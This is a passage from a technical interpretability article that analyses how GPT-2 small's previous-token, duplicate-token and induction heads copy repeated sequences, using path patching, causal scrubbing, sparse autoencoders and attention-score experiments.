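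This route uses Q-composition. If M_dup is the duplicate-token head's OV matrix, the important part of the score is

(M_dup p_1)ᵀ W_QK p_2

Elhage and colleagues call this kind of mechanism pointer arithmetic, because the model treats positions like addresses in a computer's memory. The models they studied couldn't use it because they added position information only when computing queries and keys, so heads couldn't copy that information from one token to another. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, where heads can copy them. Olsson and colleagues briefly report seeing evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, so we can't assume the K-composition account holds there.

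Both routes produce the same attention pattern and output, so a high induction score can't distinguish them. With K-composition, the crucial information is already present at B before the sequence starts to repeat, whereas with pointer arithmetic it arrives at the second A, once there is an earlier A to attend to.

Path patching could distinguish K-composition from pointer arithmetic. A researcher would run the prompt X B C D A, in which X replaces the first A, and save the previous-token head's output at B. They would then insert this output into the original run, but only in the input to the induction head's keys. If the induction head relies on K-composition, its attention to B should fall greatly. If it relies on pointer arithmetic, its attention should hardly change, because the duplicate-token head can still attend to the first A.

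A second experiment could replace the copied p_1 with p_2 in the induction head's query only. Attention should move from B to C if the head uses pointer arithmetic, but not if it uses K-composition. The results might fall in between, because attention scores are sums of terms and one head can use both mechanisms. Different heads in the same model may also use different mechanisms.

### How much the simple account explains

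Even in small models, the connections between heads are more complicated than in the two-head account. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also showed two induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the gap more directly in two-layer models without MLPs. In a replication that appeared with Olsson and colleagues' paper, it replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the previous-token head would cause. The induction head was harder to approximate with a simple rule. A rule that allowed attention only to the start token and to exact matches of the current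 token recovered about 65%, and also allowing matches on two consecutive tokens added another 10 percentage points.

Redwood then used causal scrubbing to test the connections as well as the attention patterns. In this method, a hypothesis specifies which inputs to each component matter, and the researchers replace the others with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same.

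The researchers applied the method to a model with two layers of eight heads. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 behaved like induction heads, and head 0.0 was the previous-token head. The researchers used ordinary web text and scored only predictions that followed tokens for which induction tends to be especially helpful. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 nats when the two induction heads received unrelated text. The score for a hypothesis is the percentage of this 0.053-nat difference that it recovers.

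In the simple account, the induction heads' values and queries come only from the token's own embedding, and their keys come only from what the previous-token head writes about the preceding token. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the one about queries 51%, and the one about keys 79%. Tested together, the three claims recovered only 35%.

Much of the shortfall came from other heads in the first layer. Several of them attend largely to the current token or to earlier copies of it, so they add a fairly predictable vector to each token's stream. The induction heads seem to have learned to read the token's embedding together with these additions. Allowing for this raised the figure to 62%. The model still matches the current token against previous tokens, as in the basic algorithm, but it represents each token in a more complicated way.

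The next addition did change the algorithm. The researchers let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens instead of one, and the figure rose to 76%. After "X A", the model apparently favours an earlier B that followed "X A" over one that followed "Y A". This would also help in the repeated-token task when a block contains the same token twice. Assuming that three first-layer heads always attend to the current token raised the figure to 86%. Adding a rough rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as around curly quotation marks, "a" and "to", raised it to 89%.

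*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on what appears to be the same model, since the architecture, training text and head numbers all match. It extended path patching to hypotheses made up of many routes. Every route in the hypothesis receives the original text, and the others receive a different one. The test used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts and scored every token. It was stricter in one respect, because it averaged the absolute change in loss, so an improvement on one token couldn't cancel out a deterioration on another.

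| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 35% | 28.2% |
| Plus effects of other first-layer heads on the same tokens | 62% | 48.6% |
| Plus the last three tokens in queries and keys | 76% | 55.2% |
| Final version | 89% | 73.5% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the tests scored different tokens in different ways and the hypotheses differed in detail. But in both, the simple account explained about a third of the induction heads' effect, and the same two additions explained much of the rest.

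The last step in the path-patching column, from 55.2% to 73.5%, came from allowing head 1.5's keys to depend on the attended token itself. This gain has little to do with induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the head also does what they called parroting: it raises the logits of earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what came before them. The simple account therefore scores low partly because it leaves out parroting, which the head also does on ordinary text.

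The paper's breakdown by type of token supports the same conclusion. On tokens where induction helps, the three-token version of the hypothesis explained 76% of the change, leaving 0.219 of 0.907 nats unexplained. On repeats of less common tokens, it explained 46%, leaving 0.777 of 1.444 nats unexplained. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same breakdown implies 44% for all tokens, while the paper reports 55.2% elsewhere. The difference may arise because the breakdown covers only head 1.5.

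Parroting could also help on repeated random tokens, though not enough to explain GPT-2 small's performance. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 128 tokens in the first block would have a second-block loss of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. Starting from GPT-2 small's first-block loss of 12.61, that would be a gain of 7.76 nats, or 63% of the gain that Wang measured. To reach GPT-2 small's second-block loss of 0.21, a model must also predict which of those tokens comes next.

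Neither Redwood test establishes how GPT-2 small continues a repeated sequence. Both used a two-layer model, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers with MLPs and many more routes between heads. The two-layer model also kept position vectors out of the residual stream, so its heads couldn't copy them and the tests couldn't compare K-composition with pointer arithmetic.

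## Which heads in GPT-2 small carry out these steps?

GPT-2 small has the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads that K-composition and pointer arithmetic require. They are easy to find using a repeated block of tokens, because each kind attends to a position at a known distance from the current one.

### Scoring attention by offset

Number the positions of the two blocks from 1 to 2T, ignoring any start token. For a head with attention weights A, take the average over every second-block position *i* of

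previous-token score: A(i, i − 1)

duplicate-token score: A(i, i − T)

induction score: A(i, i − T + 1)

In the prompt A B C D A B C D, T is 4 and the second B is at position 6. From there a previous-token head attends to position 5 (the second A), a duplicate-token head to position 2 (the first B), and an induction head to position 3 (the first C).

The three targets are different positions, so one head's scores can't add up to more than 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over a prompt with T = 100 would score about 0.007 on each. Only the duplicate-token and induction scores depend on the repetition. A previous-token head does the same thing in both blocks, so Wang and colleagues average its score over the whole prompt.

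### Results on repeated random tokens

Wang and colleagues were tracing the IOI circuit backwards from its output, not looking for the heads that continue a repeated sequence. They had given heads provisional labels based on their attention patterns in sentences like the one about Mary and John. To check whether those labels held outside IOI, they drew 100 tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated the block, and scored all 144 heads.

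The scores supported most of the labels. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 ranked in the top three for duplicate-token score, and 5.5 and 6.9 ranked in the top five for induction score. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because only one of the model's 10,296 pairs of heads makes up the top two for a given score, only three are within the top three, and only ten are within the top five.

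An induction head must also copy the token it attends to, so Wang and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of the correct next token. Apart from the scaling in the final LayerNorm, this is the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 largest contributors. Many of the other large contributors were late heads that handle names in IOI. This is weaker evidence than the attention scores, partly because 20 out of 144 is a generous cut-off. The measure also covers only one logit and omits a head's effects through later layers, which could be a large part of what a layer 5 head does.

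Three of the IOI heads fit their labels less well. One of them, head 0.10, attends from the second "John" to the first but also gives some attention to the words in between, so the researchers called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head. It did not show up in the duplicate-token test on random tokens, possibly because the repeated tokens were too far apart. On web text, 0.10 attends to repeats only over a short range. The two occurrences of "John" in the example sentence are six tokens apart, while the copies in the random prompt are 100 apart. The head might well have passed the test with blocks of 10 tokens.

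Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are the "fuzzy" induction heads. In IOI, both attend to the word after the first "John", as an induction head should. Head 5.8 attends to that word more than to any other token except the start token, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the name. Wang and colleagues report both matching and copying on random tokens only for 5.5 and 6.9.

They also say they did not have time to test from the weights whether the induction heads copy, or whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens and their OV matrices copy position vectors. Their evidence for this task therefore consists of attention weights and direct contributions to one logit.

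### Why the lists of induction heads differ

Wang ranked GPT-2 small's heads by induction score in 2026 and took the top five: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. This list is compatible with the 2022 results, since both tests put 5.5 and 6.9 in the top five and the earlier paper never claimed that there were only two induction heads. However, the IOI circuit is not a substitute for Wang's list, because it omits 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10 as induction heads and includes 5.8 and 5.9.

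The task explains much of this. A head was included in the IOI circuit only if it affected the answer to IOI, and the induction heads do that by sending information to the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so 7.2 and 7.10 can send information only to the two in layer 8. Head 5.1 is early enough to send information to all four, but evidently has little effect on them. It isn't unimportant in general, though, since both 5.1 and 7.10 are in the circuit for the greater-than task.

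The threshold matters even more. A top-five list has five heads because somebody chose five. Li and colleagues let the scores decide and kept the top K heads, where

K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3)

K_0.1 and K_0.3 are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3. K_elbow is the rank at which the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply, within the top 20% of heads. The rule keeps the heads up to the bend, except that it drops any that score below 0.1 and keeps all that score above 0.3.

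This rule produced the 24 to 26 induction heads. Since K can't exceed K_0.1, at least 24 heads, one in six, must have given the induction position more than 10% of their attention, several times what uniform attention would give it. These models are fine-tuned, and the original may differ somewhat. Still, the result suggests that induction heads in GPT-2 small are a matter of degree, so a list of five and a list of 24 can both be consistent with the same scores.

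The choice of positions to average over can also change a ranking. Some researchers average over the whole second block, while Wang's definition, as printed, averages only over positions from 2(T − 1) onwards. With T = 128 and a start token, that leaves the last three positions of each prompt, or 96 attention weights over 32 prompts. The printed range may be a mistake, and strong heads would probably rank high either way. But it could affect the order of heads with similar scores, especially if some attend more accurately late in the block.

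Finally, a head can attend to the right position and still have little causal effect, because it writes very little, later components don't use what it writes, or other heads write the same thing. Wang found that ablating his five heads together removes 60.8% of the induction gain, which shows that the set matters but not that each head does.

By contrast, the two fuzzy heads, 5.8 and 5.9, have a real effect despite weak attention. Neither is among the top five by induction score. Wang and colleagues tested them inside the IOI circuit, with all heads outside it ablated and two late heads that oppose the right answer also removed. The logit of the right name then exceeded that of the wrong one by 4.07. Also removing 5.9 lowered the difference to 3.33, and removing 5.8 instead lowered it to 3.83. The heads' effect on IOI doesn't guarantee that they have one on random tokens.

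### How previous-token heads find the previous position

Being a previous-token head is also a matter of degree. On ordinary web text, 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads attend more to the previous token, on average, than to a token at any other fixed distance. Head 4.11 stands out because it attends so little to anything else. The distance with the next-highest attention gets about 1% as much as the previous token, compared with 18% for head 5.6 and 33% for heads 2.2 and 3.3.

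GPT-2 small apparently finds the previous position less directly than by using the helix of position vectors, though the helix would be enough in principle. If we replace the position vectors with averages over groups of ten neighbouring positions, all ten vectors in a group are identical, so a head that relied on them to find the previous position should spread its attention over the group. Instead, heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 attend almost exactly as before, and the model's output hardly changes. Performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

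So the model must be getting the exact order of nearby tokens from somewhere else. The likely source is the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Consider a first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly, which head 0.11 nearly does. Ignoring the OV matrix and the tokens themselves, at position *i* it writes the average m_i of the position vectors so far, and

m_i = m_(i−1) + (p_i − m_(i−1)) / i

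This average changes slightly with every new token, even when p_i is the same for ten positions in a row. Later layers can therefore distinguish positions whose original vectors are identical.

One can find the position information at a given layer by feeding the model the same token 1,024 times, recording the residual stream at that layer, and subtracting its average over positions. The remainder depends on position and hardly at all on which token was used. At layer 2 it still forms a helix in nearly the same directions as the original position vectors, but the curve is different.

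Heads 2.2 and 3.3 use this later helix to attend to the previous position. Their queries point along the curve, so near the current position the scores rise as positions get later. If the queries instead pointed at the previous position's place on the curve, neighbouring positions would score nearly as high, because their points are close together. The model can't attend to future tokens, so the current position would have the highest score, but these heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one. This leaves the previous position with the highest score.

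Suppose the attention score rises by 1 with each position and the penalty for matching the current token is 3. The previous position then gets 58% of the attention, the one before that 21%, and the current position 8%. Without the penalty, the current position would get 63% and the previous one 23%. A steeper slope with a larger penalty would concentrate more attention on the previous position.

The method fails when the previous token is the same as the current one, because the penalty then applies to both and the head attends elsewhere. This happens in ordinary text, but random draws from 50,257 tokens almost never produce the same token twice in a row, so it should hardly affect the repeated-token task.

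Head 4.11 works differently. Before the softmax, its scores peak at the previous position instead of dipping at the current one. A head can't produce such a peak by matching against the current token, so 4.11 probably relies on what 2.2, 3.3 and other early previous-token heads have already written. Two interventions support this. Stopping every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts 4.11's attention. Averaging the later position information in groups of ten badly damages 2.2 when applied just before layer 2, but does very little damage to 4.11 when applied just before layer 4.

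Wang's analysis of the weights supports the same conclusion. He measured how strongly each head's matrices align with the position vectors and compared this with the alignment expected from random orientation. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position vectors more than chance, while almost all other heads read them less. This is the expected pattern if a few early heads turn positions into information about neighbouring tokens and later heads use that information.

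Head 4.11 seems to find the previous position mostly by combining signals from earlier heads, and it uses position vectors only indirectly. The evidence is mostly attention patterns in a small number of texts. How 4.11 combines the signals is less clear. One natural possibility is that the early heads write the previous token's identity into the current position, and 4.11 then attends to a nearby token that matches it.

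### From previous-token heads to induction heads

A high previous-token score doesn't show that the induction heads use a head's output. Wang addressed this from the weights, using a coupling coefficient for each pair of heads. For K-composition it is

C = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head's keys can't pick up anything the earlier head writes. For randomly oriented matrices of this size, C² averages 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

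For each of the five induction heads, head 4.11 had the highest coefficient of the 60 to 84 earlier heads that could feed it. Wang computed the coefficients without using any text, so the choice of prompt can't have influenced them. But a large coefficient shows only that the later head can read the earlier one's output. Showing that the two matrices together match identical tokens would require something like the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used. A large coefficient also doesn't show that the connection is active on a given prompt.

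Wang and colleagues tested whether the induction heads use the output of earlier heads by path patching from each earlier head into the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the strongest effects, and they also have the highest previous-token scores on random tokens. In a separate test, removing both heads from the IOI circuit lowered its logit difference from about 3.1 to 1.31. These results are good causal evidence of K-composition in GPT-2 small, though they come from short English sentences in which the induction heads mainly signal a repeated name.

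There is less evidence from copying itself. One prompt gives the model a dozen worked examples of repeating a string, then "ninja turtle pirate" to repeat. After the second "ninja", the model predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. On the K-composition account, this happens because 4.11 has written "the previous token was *ninja*" at "turtle". If so, making 4.11 write this at "pirate" instead should make the model skip a word. When 4.11's attention is changed in this way and its output is doubled, the model gives "pirate" 65% probability and "turtle" 26%.

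But without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes. The other previous-token heads presumably still mark "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and 4.11 at its normal strength can't outweigh them. Wang's ablation is consistent with this, since removing 4.11 alone reduces the induction gain by only 1.9%. Head 4.11 may be both the clearest previous-token head in the model and easy to replace. Of the possible substitutes, 2.2 and 3.3 are early enough to feed all five induction heads, while 5.6 can feed only those in layers 6 and 7.

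### What the duplicate-token heads do

Detecting a duplicate is simpler than finding the token after it. A first-layer head can do it alone, because it only has to compare two tokens' identities. GPT-2 small has three such heads in layer 0, and they differ mainly in range:

- Head 0.1 attends to identical tokens, with a preference for nearby ones that fades exponentially with distance.
- Head 0.5 attends almost equally to all identical tokens, near or far, though it treats some very common tokens, such as commas and "and", differently.
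- Head 0.10 also prefers nearby repeats, but spends only about a quarter of its attention on repeats at all.

Head 0.5 is probably in the top three for the duplicate-token score, alongside 3.0 and 0.1, given its long range. Head 3.0 is harder to characterise because a head in layer 3 can use the outputs of earlier heads as well as the tokens.

Every token is identical to itself, so a duplicate-token head also attends to the current position. In the first block of a random prompt there is usually nothing else to match. In the second block, a head that treats all copies equally gives half its attention to the current token and half to the earlier copy, so its duplicate-token score can't go much above 50%. Ignoring LayerNorm, its output is then about

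W_OV (e + ½ p_i + ½ p_(i−T))

compared with W_OV (e + p_i) for a token that has no earlier copy. The token's embedding *e* is the same in both. The only thing that changes is the position term, which shifts towards the position of the earlier copy.

Later components can use this shift, as neuron 1168 in layer 0 does. Its input from head 0.5 increases with the distance to earlier copies, so the neuron tends to respond to words that recur after a gap of a hundred tokens or more. It isn't known whether anything later in the model depends on this neuron.

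Duplicate-token heads matter in IOI. When Wang and colleagues removed heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 from their circuit, its logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.60. They also found that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on mostly the position of the first "John". Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried a different position had at least 88% of the effect of doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, which read those outputs. Replacing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. GPT-2 small therefore moves positions from one token to another, as pointer arithmetic requires.

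### Does duplicate detection help with copying?

For the repeated-token task, the evidence shows only that duplicate detection occurs. A duplicate-token head attends to any earlier copy of the current token, so its score will be high on any repeated prompt, whether or not the model uses the result. The best direct evidence comes from the IOI task and suggests that induction heads don't use it. When Wang and colleagues sent altered head outputs into the induction heads' queries at the second "John", no head had a significant effect. If the induction heads used pointer arithmetic, altering a duplicate-token head's output should have had an effect, because the altered outputs came from sentences with no repeated name and so no earlier position to point to.

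This result is only limited evidence about random tokens. The researchers altered one head at a time, which might have little effect if several duplicate-token heads supply the same position. They tested the induction heads in the IOI circuit, which doesn't include heads 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10. They also measured the effect on the choice between two names, at a distance of a few tokens. Olsson and colleagues reported signs of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, so some heads may use it even if those in the IOI circuit don't.

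Wang also found that deleting two position-related directions from the residual stream nearly abolishes copying. The previous-token heads need position information too, so this result doesn't favour pointer arithmetic.

Ablating the duplicate-token heads would not clearly show whether copying depends on duplicate detection. In layer 0, these heads also attend to the current token and add to its representation, and Redwood's work on a two-layer model suggests that induction heads learn to use such additions. Removing heads 0.1 and 0.5 could therefore harm copying even if duplicate detection played no part. A cleaner test would keep the heads but redirect their attention in the second block from the earlier copy to the current token. Their output would then look as it does in the first block, without the shift in position. If the second-block loss stayed near 0.21 nats, the model could evidently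 copy without the duplicate-token signal.

### The evidence for each head

Most of the causal evidence comes from IOI, while most of the evidence from repeated random tokens concerns attention.

| Heads | Role | Type of evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11, 2.2 | Previous-token | Two highest previous-token scores | Repeated random tokens |
| 4.11, 2.2 | Input to induction heads' keys | Path patching | IOI |
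| 4.11 | Input to induction heads' keys | Highest coupling with all five induction heads | None (weights only) |
| 4.11 | Input to induction heads' keys | Changed attention, with output doubled | Copying a short phrase |
| 3.3 | Previous-token | Attention patterns | Web text |
| 3.0, 0.1 | Duplicate-token | Among the top three duplicate-token scores | Repeated random tokens |
| 3.0, 0.1 | Signal of a repeated name | Path patching and ablation | IOI |
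| 0.5 | Duplicate-token | Attention patterns and weights | Ordinary text |
| 0.10 | Fuzzy duplicate-token | Path patching and ablation; not found by the random-token test | IOI |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Among the top five induction scores; direct contribution to the next token's logit | Repeated random tokens |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Signal of a repeated name | Path patching and ablation | IOI |
| 5.1, 7.2, 7.10 | Induction | Among the top five induction scores | Repeated random tokens |
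| 5.8, 5.9 | Fuzzy induction | Path patching and ablation | IOI |

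## Do GPT-2 small's induction heads all do the same job?

On repeated random tokens, at least five heads in GPT-2 small attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. These heads may be near copies that could replace one another, or they may respond to different kinds of repetition. The best evidence comes from the two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, which seem to differ in how much text has to repeat before they respond.

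### How a sparse autoencoder separated 5.1 from 5.5

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of GPT-2 small's attention layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites a vector as a sum of a few of them. Because it uses only a few features at a time, each one often responds to something a person can recognise, such as a repeated token.

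The vector in this case joins the 64 averaged values from each of a layer's 12 heads, before the output matrix. Each feature direction *d* therefore splits into 12 pieces, one per head, and the length of a piece indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + … + ‖d_12‖)

For each head in the model, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shares and read the passages that activated them most. The features for head 5.1 responded to what they call long-prefix induction, where at least the last two tokens repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. In "A B C … A B", the repeated prefix is "A B" and the expected next token is C. Head 5.5 mostly had features that needed only one matching token.

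Ten features judged by eye are weak evidence, and the autoencoder is imperfect. When its reconstruction replaced layer 5's real attention output, the model kept about 85% of the reduction in loss that this output provides. So Kissane and colleagues used the features only to form the hypothesis, then tested it without them.

### Tests of prefix length

One experiment used random sequences in which a prefix of known length repeats, and measured each head's attention to the token that should come next. Head 5.1's attention was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when the prefix was long. Head 5.5's attention was already about 0.7 with one matching token and rose less as the prefix grew.

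The heads' direct contributions to the correct token's logit followed the same pattern. Head 5.1's contribution increased sharply with a long prefix, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

Kissane and colleagues got the clearest result by editing real text similar to GPT-2's training data. They found passages of the form "A B C … A B" and replaced A with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped doing induction, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Because the passages were otherwise unchanged, it is hard to attribute the drop to the topic or the rarity of the words.

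Finally, they took a random sample of text and kept cases where a head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to some token other than the start token. There, 5.1 was mostly doing long-prefix induction and 5.5 mostly one-token induction. The result for 5.1 is more informative, because one-token matches are much more common than longer ones in ordinary text, so a head that responded to any match would also look like a one-token specialist. "Short-prefix head" is therefore a slightly misleading name for 5.5, which responds to long prefixes too.

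None of these experiments explains how 5.1 detects the longer match. Kissane and colleagues say they did not explain how attention patterns are computed. In principle, 5.1 could use the last two tokens in both its queries and its keys. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that both induction heads in their two-layer model detect longer matches, so induction heads don't always specialise in this way.

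### When the current token has two earlier occurrences

In the prompt "red lamp river … green lamp cloth … red lamp", where the dots stand for unrelated random words, the last word, "lamp", has occurred twice before. A one-token matcher matches only on "lamp", so it should split its attention between "river" and "cloth". A longer-prefix matcher should attend more to "river", because only the "lamp" before "river" follows "red", as the last "lamp" does.

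The scores above give a rough idea of the sizes. Suppose 5.1 gives a lone one-token match 25% of its attention and a lone two-token match 75%. Before the softmax normalises them, these matches have one-third and three times the weight of everything else in the prompt. Suppose also that 5.5 gives any lone match 70%, whatever its length. Putting both matches in the same prompt then gives:

| Type of head | Attention to "river" | Attention to "cloth" | Attention elsewhere |
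|---|---|---|---|
| One-token matcher, like 5.5 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Longer-prefix matcher, like 5.1 | 69% | 8% | 23% |

The split for head 5.5 is sensitive to the assumption that match length makes no difference. If a second matching token raised the head's attention to a lone match from 70% to 80%, the head would give 55% of its attention to "river" and 32% to "cloth".

There is also a less interesting explanation for Kissane and colleagues' results, which is that the two heads run the same algorithm at different strengths. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a theoretical paper about two-layer transformers, describes heads whose attention to a position *j* depends on how much of the text before *j* matches the current text. For two tokens, and ignoring the start token, the rule is

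A(j) ∝ exp(β₁ · [the current token matches] + β₂ · [the token before it matches])

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Each matching token therefore multiplies the attention by a fixed factor.

In a prompt of 100 positions where the two factors are equal, a factor of 33 gives a one-token match 25% of the attention and a two-token match 92%. A factor of 231 gives them 70% and nearly 100%. The softmax can therefore produce the sharp rise in 5.1's score from a simple sum, without a special mechanism for long prefixes.

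On the "lamp" prompt, 5.5 should divide its attention about equally if it is a one-token matcher, but give "river" about 99% if it is a stronger version of 5.1. The existing evidence favours the one-token account, though not conclusively. A rise in attention from 70% to nearly 100% should increase 5.5's contribution to the correct logit by about 40%, whereas Kissane and colleagues found that the contribution stayed roughly constant. However, they varied the length of a match without making two matches of different lengths compete for attention, and there seems to be no published test on GPT-2 small that does.

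### Why the standard task hides the difference

In the second copy of a block, the matching prefix grows by one token at each step. With blocks of 128 tokens, 126 of the 127 copyable predictions have a prefix of at least two tokens. A head that gave no attention to one-token matches and 90% of its attention to every longer match would still have an average induction score of 0.89.

Competing matches are also rare. Only about 10 of the 4,064 copyable predictions in Wang's 32 prompts should involve a token that occurs twice in the first block.

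In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-2 small's heads on the standard task, a random sequence repeated once, and head 5.1 had the highest induction score. A ranking based on one-token matches would put head 5.5 well above it. The induction score on the standard task is therefore a poor predictor of how a head behaves when only one token has recurred.

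A prompt that separates the heads needs the same token in at least two different contexts. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues built prompts like this for other models in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They placed five three-token episodes among random tokens. Each episode had its own context token, a middle token shared by all five episodes, and its own target token. The prompt ended with one of the context tokens followed by the shared token. The "lamp" prompt has the same design with two episodes. Bajaj and colleagues put 200 random tokens between episodes, but GPT-2 small's context window is only 1,024 tokens, so shorter gaps would be more practical.

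To use the design on GPT-2 small, a researcher would end half the prompts with "red lamp" and half with "green lamp", so that a general preference for early or recent tokens cancels out. A third set would put a new word before the final "lamp", which leaves two one-token matches. The researcher would measure each head's attention to "river" and "cloth" separately. If 5.1 determines which "lamp" the model follows, ablating it should mainly reduce the model's preference for the right continuation over the wrong one. Ablating 5.5 should make both continuations less likely.

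### Comparisons with human recall

People who study a list of words and then recall them in any order tend to follow one word with another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Ji-An and colleagues found a similar pattern in head 5.1's attention scores before the softmax. Averaged over the prompt, the scores were higher within two positions of the current token's first occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before it.

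They compared the heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, a standard account of this kind of recall. In CMR, each word is stored with a context vector that changes gradually as new words arrive:

t_i = ρ t_(i−1) + β t_i^IN

Here t_i^IN is the context that word *i* contributes, β controls how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector's length at 1. A word is more likely to be recalled when its stored context resembles the current one.

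CMR's prediction for the "lamp" prompt depends on its parameter β. In the simplest version of CMR, each word's own vector serves as its input context. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, so "river" and "cloth" match equally well. If β is 0.7, a value that Ji-An and colleagues use to illustrate human-like recall, some of "red" remains in the context. If older words are ignored, the similarity is about 0.74 for "river" and 0.49 for "cloth". So β produces both recall of neighbouring words and a preference for longer matches.

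Whether this applies to GPT-2 small's heads is unknown, because each token in Ji-An and colleagues' prompts had only one earlier match. They fitted CMR to how attention falls off around that match, so their fits don't show which of two matches a head would attend to more. A good fit also doesn't show that a head is an induction head, since a duplicate-token head fitted well too. They found that removing the best-fitting 10% of GPT-2's heads damaged its use of context on web text more than removing random heads did, but they caution that other properties of those heads might be responsible.

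Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, did a similar analysis on models with GPT-2's architecture that they trained themselves. In the models trained on Wikipedia text, the induction heads also gave higher scores to more recent tokens. Such a bias would favour the later of two equally good matches, which is the reason for balancing the order of the episodes. But the average induction score among these heads was only 0.0024 in the smaller Wikipedia model, and 0.05 in a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

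### Other induction heads and other jobs

The difference between 5.1 and 5.5 may not extend to the other three of Wang's five induction heads. Kissane and colleagues describe 6.9 and 7.10 simply as induction heads and 7.2 as doing "non-standard induction". They didn't test how these three heads respond to prefix length.

Some of these heads may also do more than induction. Kissane and colleagues found only 14 heads in the whole model whose ten leading features were all closely related, and concluded that about 90% of heads have at least two jobs. They confirmed by ablation that one head, 10.2, helps both to copy digits and to complete web addresses. For most other heads, the evidence is one person's reading of the head's ten leading features.

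The autoencoders also changed the account of what induction heads contribute to IOI. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", but had not determined how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that notably affected the answer. All three responded to a repeated token that had earlier come just before or after "and".

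One experiment replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One alteration changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". On a scale where 0% is the effect of zeroing these outputs, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%, so the size of the effect depends on the wording, but all six reduced the preference more than the much larger alteration did.

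Ordinary induction could produce part of this signal. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", the token after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head that attends there would pick up "and" without using a position vector. That weakens the argument from IOI that GPT-2 small moves position vectors between tokens, as pointer arithmetic requires. In a short sentence, moving a name usually also changes which side of "and" it is on, and an experiment that changes both doesn't show whether the later heads use the name's position or its side of "and".

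## What do the last layers do to the prediction?

GPT-2 small's five clearest induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, so their output passes through at least four more layers before it reaches the unembedding. Some heads in the later layers raise the correct token's logit and others lower it. A few neurons in the last layer shrink all the logits together, which lowers the model's confidence but rarely changes which token it ranks first.

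### Late heads for and against the correct token

Wang and colleagues found the late heads when they measured each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit on repeated random tokens. Most of the three name-mover heads from IOI (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and the eight backup name-mover heads raised this logit. The backup heads copy names in IOI mainly when the regular name-mover heads are missing. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the correct token's logit. They also lower the logit of the right name in IOI, which is why the paper calls them negative name-mover heads.

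A separate test suggests why heads that handle names would matter for random tokens. The researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each name-mover head, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, it was 98% of the time when the sign of the OV matrix was reversed. The name-mover heads therefore seem to raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, and the negative heads seem to lower it. Both may well do the same with other tokens.

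That leaves open how the late heads find the right position in a random sequence. They may use the induction heads' prediction. Once the induction heads have raised the logit of "seven" at the second "river", the residual stream there contains something close to the unembedding vector for "seven". A late head can match this vector against the first "seven" and copy that token again. In that case, the late heads would amplify the induction heads' prediction, and removing the induction heads would also stop the late heads from copying "seven".

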